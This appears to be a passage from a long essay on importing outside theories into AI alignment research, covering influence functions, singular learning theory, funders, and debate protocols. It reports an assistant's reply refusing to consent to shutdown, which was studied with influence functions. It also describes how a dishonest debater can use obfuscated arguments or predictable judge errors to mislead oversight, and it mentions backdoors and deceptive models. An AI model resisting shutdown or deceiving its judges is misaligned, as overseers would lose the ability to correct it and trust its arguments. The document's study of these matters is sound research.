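The paper's applications are less informative about non-convex models than they look. One uses Inception, a large image network, but Koh and Liang froze every layer except the last, which makes training equivalent to logistic regression. They used ordinary logistic regression to predict hospital readmissions and to classify spam. All three models have convex losses, so the claim that influence functions "remain accurate" as convexity degrades rests mainly on the one small network.

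Grosse and colleagues are the clearest counterexample to the charge that researchers don't report the assumptions that fail. In their introduction, just before they summarise their main findings, they list five limitations, starting with the poor match between influence functions and retraining. They also point out that they studied only pretrained models, although the safety of an assistant depends heavily on fine-tuning. They calculated influence only for the parameters in the feed-forward layers, and searched only a fraction of the training text. But in the abstract they ask how the model would change if a given sequence were added to the training set, without mentioning that their estimates measure something else. Someone who reads only the abstract will probably misunderstand what they measured.

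The contrast is sharper in the paper by Urdshals and colleagues. In their introduction, they say the estimate of the learning coefficient has "a sound theoretical foundation". In an appendix, they list "several serious problems" with how researchers estimate it in practice, including gaps in the theory of the sampling method and implausibly low values for large networks. In another, they call the assumption of independent data "a severe theoretical weakness" for applications to language. They do acknowledge in their conclusion that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

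Admitting that an assumption fails may also have no effect on the argument. Murfet and colleagues describe two earlier papers that used the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a bell curve, to explain why neural networks generalise. Both papers acknowledged that the approximation was inappropriate for neural networks but relied on it anyway. When Murfet and colleagues tried it on small networks, its prediction errors were at least ten times as large as those of the other approximations they tested.

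The preference-model papers report the least about their assumptions. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* adopts the Bradley–Terry formula from earlier work, fits a reward network, and concludes that a policy that maximises the learned reward also maximises the probability of satisfying people's preferences. This follows only if the formula describes how people choose and the network has learned the right scores, but the derivation omits both conditions. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) likewise goes straight from the training loss to calling the reward model "a useful proxy for human preferences".

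Christiano and colleagues needed a caveat less. Many of their tasks were Atari games and simulated robot problems with known rewards, so they could measure the agent's performance without assuming anything about how people choose. Their claim that the method solves those tasks would hold even if the Bradley–Terry model were completely wrong.

### Explanations for silence

Researchers may leave failed assumptions unreported because the code runs whether or not the theorem applies. This explanation fits preference models well, since fitting one returns a score for every response no matter how inconsistent the judgments are. It fits influence functions and singular learning theory less well. Koh and Liang approximated the inverse Hessian by summing a series, which diverges when there is negative curvature. The samplers for the learning coefficient can also diverge, or return an impossible negative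 value. Researchers who run into these failures have to find out why, which may be part of the reason they write about the assumptions more often.

Koh and Liang explained that damping amounts to adding a penalty on the parameters. Because damping also removes the warning, authors could have presented it only as a matter of numerical stability. Five years later, Bae and colleagues measured how far this and the other departures move the estimate from the effect of retraining. The early papers could hardly have disclosed a consequence that nobody had worked out, but authors no longer have that excuse. Sindlinger and colleagues said in one sentence that the standard repairs change the target.

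Evaluating a method on a substitute task can also hide the problem. Bae and colleagues report that researchers often evaluate influence functions by how many deliberately corrupted examples they find, because the functions match retraining poorly. Koh and Liang had introduced a version of this task as an application, flipping 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails. Checking emails in order of influence repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss. But a good score on this task doesn't show that the method can predict the effect of retraining, and it doesn't tell developers which part of the estimator to improve. This probably best explains why people kept using influence functions on deep networks after comparisons with retraining had given poor results.

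Assumptions can also get lost in a chain of citations. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to language tasks, gives the formula and refers readers to Koh and Liang for proofs. Koh and Liang restate the convexity assumption in their appendix, but call their derivation "not fully rigorous" and refer readers to statistics textbooks. Citing the original isn't enough to prevent this, since both of the 2025 preference papers that pass over the conditions cite the Bradley–Terry model's original source.

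Commercial success probably matters most for preference models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* can call the formula a useful approximation and move on to the training code, because readers already know that the method produces chatbots people use. Singular learning theory has no comparable product, so its supporters have to defend the theory itself. Both this explanation and the one about code predict the least discussion of assumptions in work on preference models, so we can't tell from the record which matters more.

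### When going beyond the proof is reasonable

Applied scientists often use methods in conditions where no one has proved they work. Bradley used a large-sample approximation for small taste tests, which was reasonable because he had exact values to check it against. Using a method this way is defensible when there is an independent test that resembles the intended use closely enough.

Wang and Murfet (2026) provide a good example from singular learning theory in *Patterning*. The theory predicts that if two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner will favor the one with the lower learning coefficient. The networks in the paper's experiments learn by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet say in a footnote that the link between the two kinds of learning "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", so they tested it.

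Wang and Murfet trained networks to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms could get every training example right. One checks whether the brackets nest properly, and the other only checks whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the learning coefficient of each algorithm. They then changed the training data to raise the coefficient of the algorithm they didn't want, and retrained. The share of networks that learned each algorithm shifted as predicted. Someone who doubts the theorem can still accept this result, although it is only weak evidence about large language models.

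The test by Urdshals and colleagues is less independent. They measured how coarsely they could round a language model's weights before the loss rose by 0.5, and compared this with the estimated learning coefficient. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the two rose together almost linearly over much of training, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 after the researchers excluded some checkpoints from the fit. But the estimator also works by disturbing the weights and measuring how much the loss rises, so the two measurements could agree closely even if the estimate were far from the true coefficient. The result supports the narrower claim that the estimate can be used to predict how well a model will compress.

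The defence fails when researchers use the theory for its guarantee. Suppose a developer argues that training will not produce a deceptive model because the deceptive solution has a higher learning coefficient. The developer needs a theorem because no experiment can cover every situation in which the model might deceive someone. If the theorem's conditions don't hold, the argument is unsupported, even if the theory has a long record of useful measurements elsewhere.

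Singular learning theory has demanding conditions. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics and Machine Learning Theory* (2024), which discusses the theory and alignment, notes that even a huge sample is "far smaller than the infinity" for a deep network. Murfet and colleagues explain that, with $n$ training examples and a learning coefficient of $\lambda$, the theory predicts an average error of about $\lambda/n$ only for predictions that average over the whole posterior. For a single trained network, the constant is generally larger than $\lambda$. A safety argument that quoted $\lambda/n$ for an ordinary network would be using a guarantee that applies to a different predictor.

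The same problem arises with data deletion. A developer might use influence scores alone to promise that a model now behaves as if it had never seen someone's writing. That promise assumes the scores match the effect of retraining without the writing, which the evidence doesn't support.

### A disclosure statement

A useful statement names the assumption, indicates whether it holds, and explains what any repair changed. It also describes the test, including the size of the model, and identifies the conclusions the test doesn't support. Authors should put its most important sentence in the abstract, next to the claim it limits.

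Grosse and colleagues disclosed nearly everything that such a statement needs. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to consent to being shut down, for which they ranked the most influential training texts. A statement for that example could read:

> Influence functions assume that the training loss is strongly convex and that training reached its minimum. Neither is true of our 52-billion-parameter model. We used damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix, so our scores approximate the proximal Bregman response function, not the effect of retraining. We checked the approximation on models with up to 810 million parameters, but did not test whether it predicts the effect of retraining. The reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, but we calculated influence for a pretrained model, using only its feed-forward layers and a fraction of its training text. Our ranking suggests which texts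 to read first, but it does not show that the assistant would consent to a shutdown if we retrained it without those texts.

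## Finding the people and the compute

Few groups could have done the study by Grosse and colleagues. It needed people who could approximate the curvature of a 52-billion-parameter model, and access to such a model and its training text, which Anthropic owned. A group that wants to borrow a theory may lack the people, the compute or the access, and money spent on something other than what it lacks is mostly wasted.

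### Who carried influence functions across

The paper came out under Anthropic's name, but its title page lists the three lead authors, Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, under the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre. The paper credits Nelson Elhage with the core infrastructure. Koh and Liang gave feedback, according to the acknowledgements.

None of the three lead authors came from robust statistics. In *Roger Grosse*, an early Future of Life Institute profile, Grosse calls his style "theory-driven empiricism" and says he had mostly worked on understanding and improving neural networks. In 2015 he and James Martens devised K-FAC to train networks faster. Koh and Liang had already supplied the statistics, and the Toronto group added the knowledge of optimisation that the method needed to run on a large model.

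Grosse is both an associate professor at Toronto and a member of Anthropic's alignment science team. Anil finished his doctorate under Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton and moved to Anthropic. Bae kept working on influence functions with other groups. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Juhan Bae*, includes a 2025 paper with Bruno Mlodozeniec on image-generating models and another with Laura Ruis. He also wrote Kronfluence, a free software library that calculates EK-FAC influence scores. Bae therefore helped define the PBRF, scale up the estimator and write software that lets others use it, which suggests that few people brought this theory into alignment research.

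David Duvenaud, whom the paper thanks for feedback, is an example of someone who took leave. A copy of his biography, *David Duvenaud*, describes him as a Toronto professor who recently finished an extended sabbatical at Anthropic. The categories can overlap, and public pages are a poor guide to them. One undated version of the Vector Institute's page *Roger Grosse* lists him as on leave, and another version does not.

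### A mathematician, a causal group and a complexity theorist

Daniel Murfet fits the usual picture of a bridging researcher better. At the University of Melbourne he worked on algebraic geometry, the field behind singular learning theory. *Announcing Timaeus* introduced a non-profit that applies the theory to alignment, and listed Murfet as its research director while he was still at Melbourne. In *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile for the training programme MATS, he says he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus.

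Murfet also trained others. Liam Carroll wrote a master's thesis under him in 2021 and later joined the Gradient Institute, where Timaeus helps fund his position. The University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* describes a programme that Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson started in November 2025 for mathematicians who want to contribute to AI safety but lack "a clear entry point". One of its speakers was Edmund Lau, lead author of the paper on the local learning coefficient, who now works at the UK AI Security Institute.

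Tom Everitt took a more ordinary route, finishing a doctorate on the safety of artificial general intelligence at the Australian National University in 2018 and becoming a researcher at DeepMind. He came to influence diagrams from the theory of AI rather than decision analysis. He belongs to the Causal Incentives Working Group, a loose collaboration between DeepMind and universities including Oxford and Imperial College London. Proving theorems about diagrams takes almost no compute, so doctoral students could contribute without access to DeepMind's models. This may also help explain why the theorems outnumber the experiments.

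Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, began a two-year leave at OpenAI in 2022 to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. The best-known result was a watermark for text. A language model normally picks its next token at random, with each token $i$ having probability $p_i$. Aaronson's scheme uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$. Each token still has probability $p_i$ of being picked, so someone without the key sees nothing unusual. But the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers. When two tokens are equally likely, the chosen one's number averages 2/3 instead of 1/2, and over a few hundred tokens someone with the key can detect the difference.

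This scheme borrows neatly from cryptography, and an OpenAI engineer built a prototype. But Aaronson described it in talks, not in a full paper, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had a working text watermark it had not released, partly out of concern that it would put off users. A watermark also helps against misuse, such as passing off generated text as one's own, but does not make a model try to do what people want. Aaronson's leave did not produce a theory of alignment with the scope of singular learning theory, but two years is a short time to expect one, so his case is weak evidence about whether complexity theory can help.

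### What a bridging researcher supplies

Some teams borrowed a theory without having a specialist in it. Christiano and colleagues, who used the Bradley–Terry formula, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and none of them came from mathematical psychology. Ghorbani and Zou, who used the Shapley value, were machine-learning researchers at Stanford, not game theorists. Both formulas fit on one line and textbooks explain them, but the learning coefficient takes longer to learn. The need for a specialist probably depends on how hard it is for an outsider to tell what the theory requires.

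Doing without a theorist can still delay research. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved their result about Borda count in 2023, six years after the paper by Christiano and colleagues. A social choice theorist on the original team might have asked much earlier what happens when annotators disagree.

A specialist's most valuable knowledge is which assumptions can be dropped. Someone who knows only that influence functions need a strongly convex loss might give up on applying them to neural networks or ignore the problem. Bae and colleagues knew the optimisation literature well enough to find an objective for which the derivation works. Murfet could likewise tell Skalse which conditions of singular learning theory were in doubt and which criticisms he accepted.

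Specialists also know what already exists, so they can help prevent the reinvention that borrowing theory is meant to avoid. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to "reinvent" methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

Working inside a laboratory also gives researchers access to models and a reason to ask particular questions. Many of the replies that Grosse and colleagues studied, including the refusal to be shut down, came from conversations with Anthropic's own assistant. A statistician at a university could have improved the estimator without seeing such a reply. Researchers inside a laboratory can also share what they know with people outside it. According to MATS's *Roger Grosse*, Grosse offers trainees "shovel-ready projects", such as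 using data attribution to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

### Evidence on working in two places

Six imports are too few to show whether joint appointments have any effect. The best-known evidence comes from biotechnology. In 1998, Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Jeff Armstrong studied Californian firms and counted the articles each firm's scientists wrote with "star" academics, those with the most genetic-sequence discoveries. For an average firm, five such articles were associated with about five more products in development, 3.5 more on the market and 860 more employees. They found little sign that firms benefited just from being near a university.

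These effects are large, but they come from regressions on observed collaborations, so stars may have chosen firms that were already likely to succeed. Products and employees are also poor measures of what an alignment researcher wants, which is true knowledge that others can check. The study does support the narrower idea that difficult new knowledge spreads more through people working together than through published papers. The careers of Bae and Murfet fit this.

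Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities went on to found fewer AI companies and raise less money. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less. If so, a joint appointment that keeps a professor teaching could help a small field more than a full move to industry. Singular learning theory, for example, has few people who can supervise a thesis on it.

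The worry about independence has better evidence, though again from another field. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies with industry sponsors reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the gap.

AI companies may also influence which results appear. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers. He said that most of their comments concerned appearances, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. This is one person's account of one company, and Transformer's main funder is also a major funder of AI safety groups, some of which compete with the companies for researchers. Grosse and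 colleagues list their method's limitations in their introduction, which is some evidence that Anthropic let them be frank about it. But published papers can't show whether researchers avoided other projects because they expected them to fail review.

Before starting a joint post with a company, an academic should get written agreement that they can publish negative results. This matters more than usual when the research applies a borrowed theory, because the most useful thing the academic learns there may be that the theory fails on the company's largest model.

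### When a larger model changed the finding

Grosse and colleagues ran the same influence-function analysis on models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest models anyone had previously analyzed this way were image models with 300 million parameters.

For the smallest model, the top 20 training texts for the assistant's refusal to be shut down all shared short strings of tokens with the reply but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches after the American Revolution, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top text was a science fiction passage in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man near death in a desert.

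Other replies followed the same pattern:

| Reply | A top text for 810 million parameters | A top text for 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for making paperclips | The word "paper", over and over | An article on machines that want to preserve themselves |
| Sum about selling hair clips | A lawsuit about clips on a lift | A worked example of averaging numbers of friends |
| Refusal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody that mentions a "race to the bottom" | A discussion of how to design a cleaning robot's objective |

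The strength of the influence also changed with model size. In one joke reply, Justin Bieber was prime minister of Canada and had made Nickelback the official government band. For the smallest model, a text about Nickelback scored 2.57, which implies that adding one more copy to the training data would make the reply about 13 times as likely. For the largest model, the paper shows a political satire about a Scottish island that scored 0.096, which implies that one more copy would make the reply about 10% more likely.

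Grosse and colleagues also translated two of the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the ten English texts that had ranked as most influential for the originals. These texts had almost no influence on the translated replies in the smallest model, but their influence grew gradually with model size.

Model size changed the answer to the question that motivated the study. Grosse and colleagues concluded from the largest model that the assistant's plea was imitation at the level of themes, but someone with only the smallest model would have concluded that it was a patchwork of matching phrases. Size mattered much less for simple facts, where the top 100 texts often contained the necessary information for every model.

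There are several reasons to be cautious about the comparison. All four models were smaller than the assistant whose replies Grosse and colleagues studied. The smallest would probably never have written most of those replies, and when a model would not give a reply, a matching phrase may be the best available explanation of it. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF only for models of up to 810 million parameters, and the largest model needed a further approximation to fit in memory. They also filtered out texts whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, and for some replies they displayed the second, third or fourth text instead of the first. As a partial check, they showed paid workers who knew nothing about the experiment the top texts for seven replies, and the workers found a majority of the texts relevant.

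I would still expect the broad trend to survive these objections, mainly because of the translation test.

 The test produced a number at every model size and did not depend on anyone's reading of the texts.

### What groups managed with less

Sindlinger and colleagues, four researchers at the IT University of Copenhagen, used only models smaller than the smallest of those sizes. Their largest used the GPT-2 medium design, with about 355 million parameters, and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ for the longest run at that size. A single A100, a common data-centre chip, would need about a day at 40% of its top speed, which costs around $50 at $2 an hour.

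This low cost let them retrain without the sentences they were studying. Retraining a 52-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 27,000 times as much compute, or $1.4 million, each time. Even a company would hesitate to spend that much to study four grammatical phenomena. The work on small models therefore produced a kind of evidence that the more expensive work did not, though the comparison across sizes gives a reason to doubt that the results carry over to larger models.

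The group was limited by its training data as well as by compute. They first wanted to test facts on a collection of openly licensed texts, but for only 601 of the 7,731 facts in their benchmark did both halves appear together more than ten times. The model trained on those texts got 3.6% of the facts right, compared with 7.1% and 10.1% for the two original GPT-2 models. Switching to Wikipedia solved the problem better than more chips would have. The project also relied heavily on the group's knowledge of linguistics, since they had to train a parser to find the sentences to remove. They calculated the influence scores with Bergson, a shared software library, and released their own code, models and 10 billion parsed tokens.

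Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles could test singular learning theory because the non-profit EleutherAI had released Pythia-1B and its checkpoints. Others had already applied the theory's estimates to larger models, including Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion. The Los Angeles group added an independently identified circuit and a check on the sampler, neither of which required a larger model.

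Methods that need less compute also help. *Louis Jaburi*, a publications page at the non-profit FAR.AI, summarises a February 2026 paper in which simple approximations matched or beat standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times as fast. The approximations did worse on data very different from the model's training data, which is often the case that matters for safety.

What a university needs from a model's developer depends on the method:

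| Method | What the group needs besides compute |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The model's weights |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training text |
| Learning coefficients during training | Saved checkpoints and suitable data |
| Data Shapley in one run | Control of the training run |
| Tests by retraining | The training text and the training settings |
| Reward models | Human judgments, with a record of who made each one |

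Many companies release a model's weights without its training text. Researchers can use such a model for patching, but they can't rank the texts it learned from. Pythia comes with its weights, checkpoints and training text, which helps explain why so many of these studies use it. However, it dates from 2023 and is far behind current models.

### Telling a shortage of people from a shortage of compute

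Laboratories with many chips also tend to hire the researchers who know how to use them, so comparing these laboratories with universities mixes the effects of people and compute. Transformer reports that some company employees say they have little more access to top models than academics do, which further complicates the comparison.

Skill can also replace compute, as EK-FAC shows. Grosse and colleagues also compared each training text with dozens of queries at once, so they had to calculate each text's gradient only once. Without these ideas, the study would have needed more compute than it actually used.

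Even there, a rough calculation suggests that chips were easier to get than the model and its training text, which belonged to Anthropic and which no grant could have bought. Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. Calculating the gradients for the largest model would take about 150 days on one A100, or $7,000 at the same rental price. A good research grant could have covered the cost even if it was ten times that.

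A group can find out whether it lacks expertise or compute by starting with the smallest case that has a known answer, such as a network with two weights or a training set of twelve examples. If nobody in the group can say what the exact quantity is there, or which assumption fails in the real case, the group needs someone who can. More compute would only give it a more precise number that nobody can interpret. For example, when Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampler moved Pythia-1B's weights too far, drawing more samples would not have helped.

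If the small case works, the group should repeat the analysis on three or four models of increasing size, such as the Pythia models from 70 million parameters up to the largest it can afford. If the result keeps changing with size, as the cross-lingual influence did, that trend is a good argument for more compute, and the group can include it in its application. If the result stays the same, there is little reason to pay for a larger model, though the result might still change at larger sizes. If a suitable model exists but its developer won't release the training text or checkpoints, the group will need an agreement with the developer, possibly through a joint appointment.

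A group should usually try the cheaper remedies first. A specialist can often spot a failed assumption in an afternoon, and the group can train a small model on a rented chip in a day. After trying both, it will know much better whether to ask for funding for a salary, a cluster or someone else's data.

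## Choosing which theory to fund

A group that knows which theory it needs still has to find funding. Some funders also look for theory by publishing open problems for mathematicians, economists or physicists who have never worked on AI safety. The money available has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, though only part of this supports theory.

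### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The questions in the fund's research agenda are sorted largely by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Its staff suggest that readers go straight to their own field, and say they deliberately chose areas they think the AI safety community underrates. They also warn that some fields get more detail only because UK AISI's researchers and their collaborators had already worked on them.

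Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, had sought help from other fields before. In 2019 he and Amanda Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that training methods that rely on human judgment can fail because of human biases, and asked social scientists to test these methods with people playing the part of the machines.

Within each discipline, the agenda usually starts from a safety problem. One example in The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* is the backdoor, a hidden change that makes a network misbehave only when it receives a particular trigger. The agenda turns this into a question that a complexity theorist can work on without knowing much about AI: is there a natural class of functions that one can efficiently defend against backdoors but not efficiently learn from examples?

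The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists five criteria for the first screening: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 of the 101 won funding, fewer than one in thirteen of all applications.

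New partners brought the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants go up to £1 million and occasionally higher, but even if these 60 projects used the whole fund, they would average £450,000 each. UK AISI announced that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026.

One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, with colleagues. They work on mechanism design and information design, which study how rules, incentives and access to information affect what people do. A company can build an AI negotiator that forgets what the other side revealed last week, which it can't make a human do. Part of the project is to work out what this makes possible. Their theory usually assumes agents that pursue their goals well, but most of the language models that Everitt, Richens and others tested in 2025 fell short of that.

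Another grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for a training algorithm based on physics. A third went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom The Alignment Project also lists as an expert adviser. Overlaps like this are hard to avoid in a small field, but a funder should publicly explain how it handles them.

None of the five criteria specifically covers whether a borrowed theory's assumptions hold, although reviewers could raise this under feasibility. UK AISI could also supply some of the missing evidence about failed imports. The 41 shortlisted projects it turned down passed the same screening as the 60 it funded. If it followed both groups for five years and published every project's outcome, other funders would learn how often imports fail and whether reviewers can predict which ones will.

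### Other funders' searches

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, started from the goal of making powerful AI safe. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) suggested that scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs might together achieve this. This led to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. One of its original aims was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which requires a verified guarantee of safety.

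A certificate is a useful kind of proof for this purpose because it is easy to check, though it may be hard to find. Suppose a controller halves $x$, a power grid's deviation from its target, every second. Then $x^2$ falls to a quarter of its value each second, which proves that the deviation shrinks toward zero from any starting point, so nobody has to simulate every case.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains two later changes. AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to tools that help AI agents produce verified work. International agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity as its first application. In August 2026, ARIA moved the whole area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

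The new plan offers less assurance about AI itself, since a proof that a program is correct doesn't show what the system that wrote it is trying to do. But its assumptions are easier to check, because a programming language, unlike a city, can be defined exactly. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. A commenter replied, correctly, that the known laws of physics cover all ordinary experience, but nobody can calculate a crowd's behaviour from particle physics. A better reply, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that the model of the world need not be complete or as precise as possible, and that a monitor can switch to a backup system when events depart from the model. Engineers already use similar methods in aviation and railways.

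ARIA also chose a source discipline in advance, since Ammann is betting on category theory to combine different kinds of models in one framework. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 smaller projects, with budgets of up to £500,000, that try other mathematical approaches.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* instead sorts research by problem, such as how to oversee systems whose work people can't directly evaluate. An economist or physicist reading it has to work out what their field could contribute.

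Fellowships can help with that. PIBBSS, which Ammann co-founded, has brought researchers from biology, physics and the social sciences into alignment for a few months at a time since 2022. Applications to MATS have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Lionel Levine, a mathematician, has published more than 100 pages of open problems that Claude and GPT generated while he was writing a survey. Generating problems this way costs very little, but someone still has to find out which of them matter.

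### An institute for mathematicians

In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto and Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Tsimerman, a professor, had won the Fields Medal in July. According to Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, he had announced that he would join OpenAI before he started the institute with Critch. They plan to hire dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields.

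*Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that up to 30 mathematics professors will spend a semester in the San Francisco Bay Area working with developers of advanced models. The first full semester starts in January 2027. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman says that nobody yet has the right ideas for safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable working without knowing the answer. MAISI will use seminars and working groups, and will publish lecture notes or blog posts when peer review would take too long.

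Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million, which it approved 12 days after its first conversation about the institute. That was probably too little time to judge a theory, though it was enough to judge the founders. The speed matters less than it would for a project built on one theorem, because MAISI's mathematicians will choose their theories later. MAISI will have to check those theories itself. Publishing without peer review makes it easier to report failures quickly but removes an outside check.

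Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new non-profit led by Irving. Its founding team comes from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, and includes Daniel Murfet. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's £27 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and how much compute the organisation needs. Neither condition requires any of its theories to have paid off.

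### Debate as an interactive proof

Many of the Alignment Project's questions concern debate, which Resolution also plans to study. The theory behind debate comes from computational complexity, which classifies questions by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with their length. Complexity theorists also study *interactive proofs*, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted helper. Shafi Goldwasser, who introduced the idea with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in 1985, now advises the Alignment Project.

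In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a person could judge debates about questions too hard to answer alone.

A board game shows why this might work. Suppose someone wants to know whether White can force a win within 20 moves, counting both sides' moves, and each position allows 30 of them. There are about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ ways to play. But if one expert plays White, another plays Black, and both play perfectly, a judge who knows only the rules can watch a single game and see who wins. Mathematically, the question has the form

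$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots \forall x_n \;\; \phi(x_1, \ldots, x_n).$$

The question is whether White has a first move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a next move, and so on, until $\phi$ (White wins) is true. One debater chooses White's moves (marked $\exists$), the other chooses Black's (marked $\forall$), and the judge checks $\phi$ once.

A polynomial-time judge takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can check answers to questions in the class NP by reading a single written argument, because every true answer in NP has a short proof that is easy to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debate with optimal play extends this to PSPACE, the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much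 larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

The result assumes perfect players, and finding perfect moves could take longer than the age of the universe. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest side needs only about as much computation as the task itself. Suppose the task is to decide which of 1,024 medical papers report a harmful side effect. One debater gives a verdict on every paper, the other disputes one verdict, and the judge reads only that paper. An honest debater has to read each paper once. In the simplest version of the theorem, the number of human judgments stays fixed as the task grows, even if the dishonest side has exponentially more computing time.

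Debate relies on the honest debater being able to find the mistake in a dishonest argument. But in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics problems, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could build a long argument whose flaw nobody could find. They called these obfuscated arguments.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater offers two subclaims, that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that it has none in the upper half. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so one subclaim must be false, but finding out which one could require factoring the number. The honest debater could show the judge the quick test, but an informal argument about a business plan may have no equivalent test.

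Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras answered with *prover–estimator debate* in 2025. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability instead of naming the false one. The prover then picks a probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the factoring example, the estimator can give each subclaim a 50% probability. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't tell which probability to challenge.

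Their theorem requires *stability*, roughly meaning that small errors in the probabilities must not change the final answer much. An argument with 100 necessary and independent steps is unstable. If each step is certain but the estimator gives it 99%, the conclusion appears to have a 37% chance of being true. A conclusion that rests on the majority of 100 independent pieces of evidence, each of which is right 70% of the time, is stable. The majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, even if the 70% falls to 69%. But if all 100 pieces come from one source, the majority is right only 70% of the time, which is why the agenda has a separate set of problems on recognising independent evidence.

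The Alignment Project lists other gaps. The prover has to estimate probabilities accurately, and the estimator needs a certain factor more computing power than the prover. The proof that a suitable estimator exists uses an algorithm that takes exponential time. The theorem also assumes that everyone knows which parts of an argument are unstable, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

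### The judge and the experiments

All these protocols depend on the judge being able to settle the small question at the end correctly. High average accuracy isn't enough, because a judge who assesses 95% of the 1,024 medical papers correctly still gets about 51 wrong, and a dishonest debater who can predict those errors will dispute one of those papers. Repeating the question helps with random mistakes, but not with mistakes that every judge makes. The Alignment Project calls such systematic human error a major problem and asks whether the estimator could block questions that exploit it.

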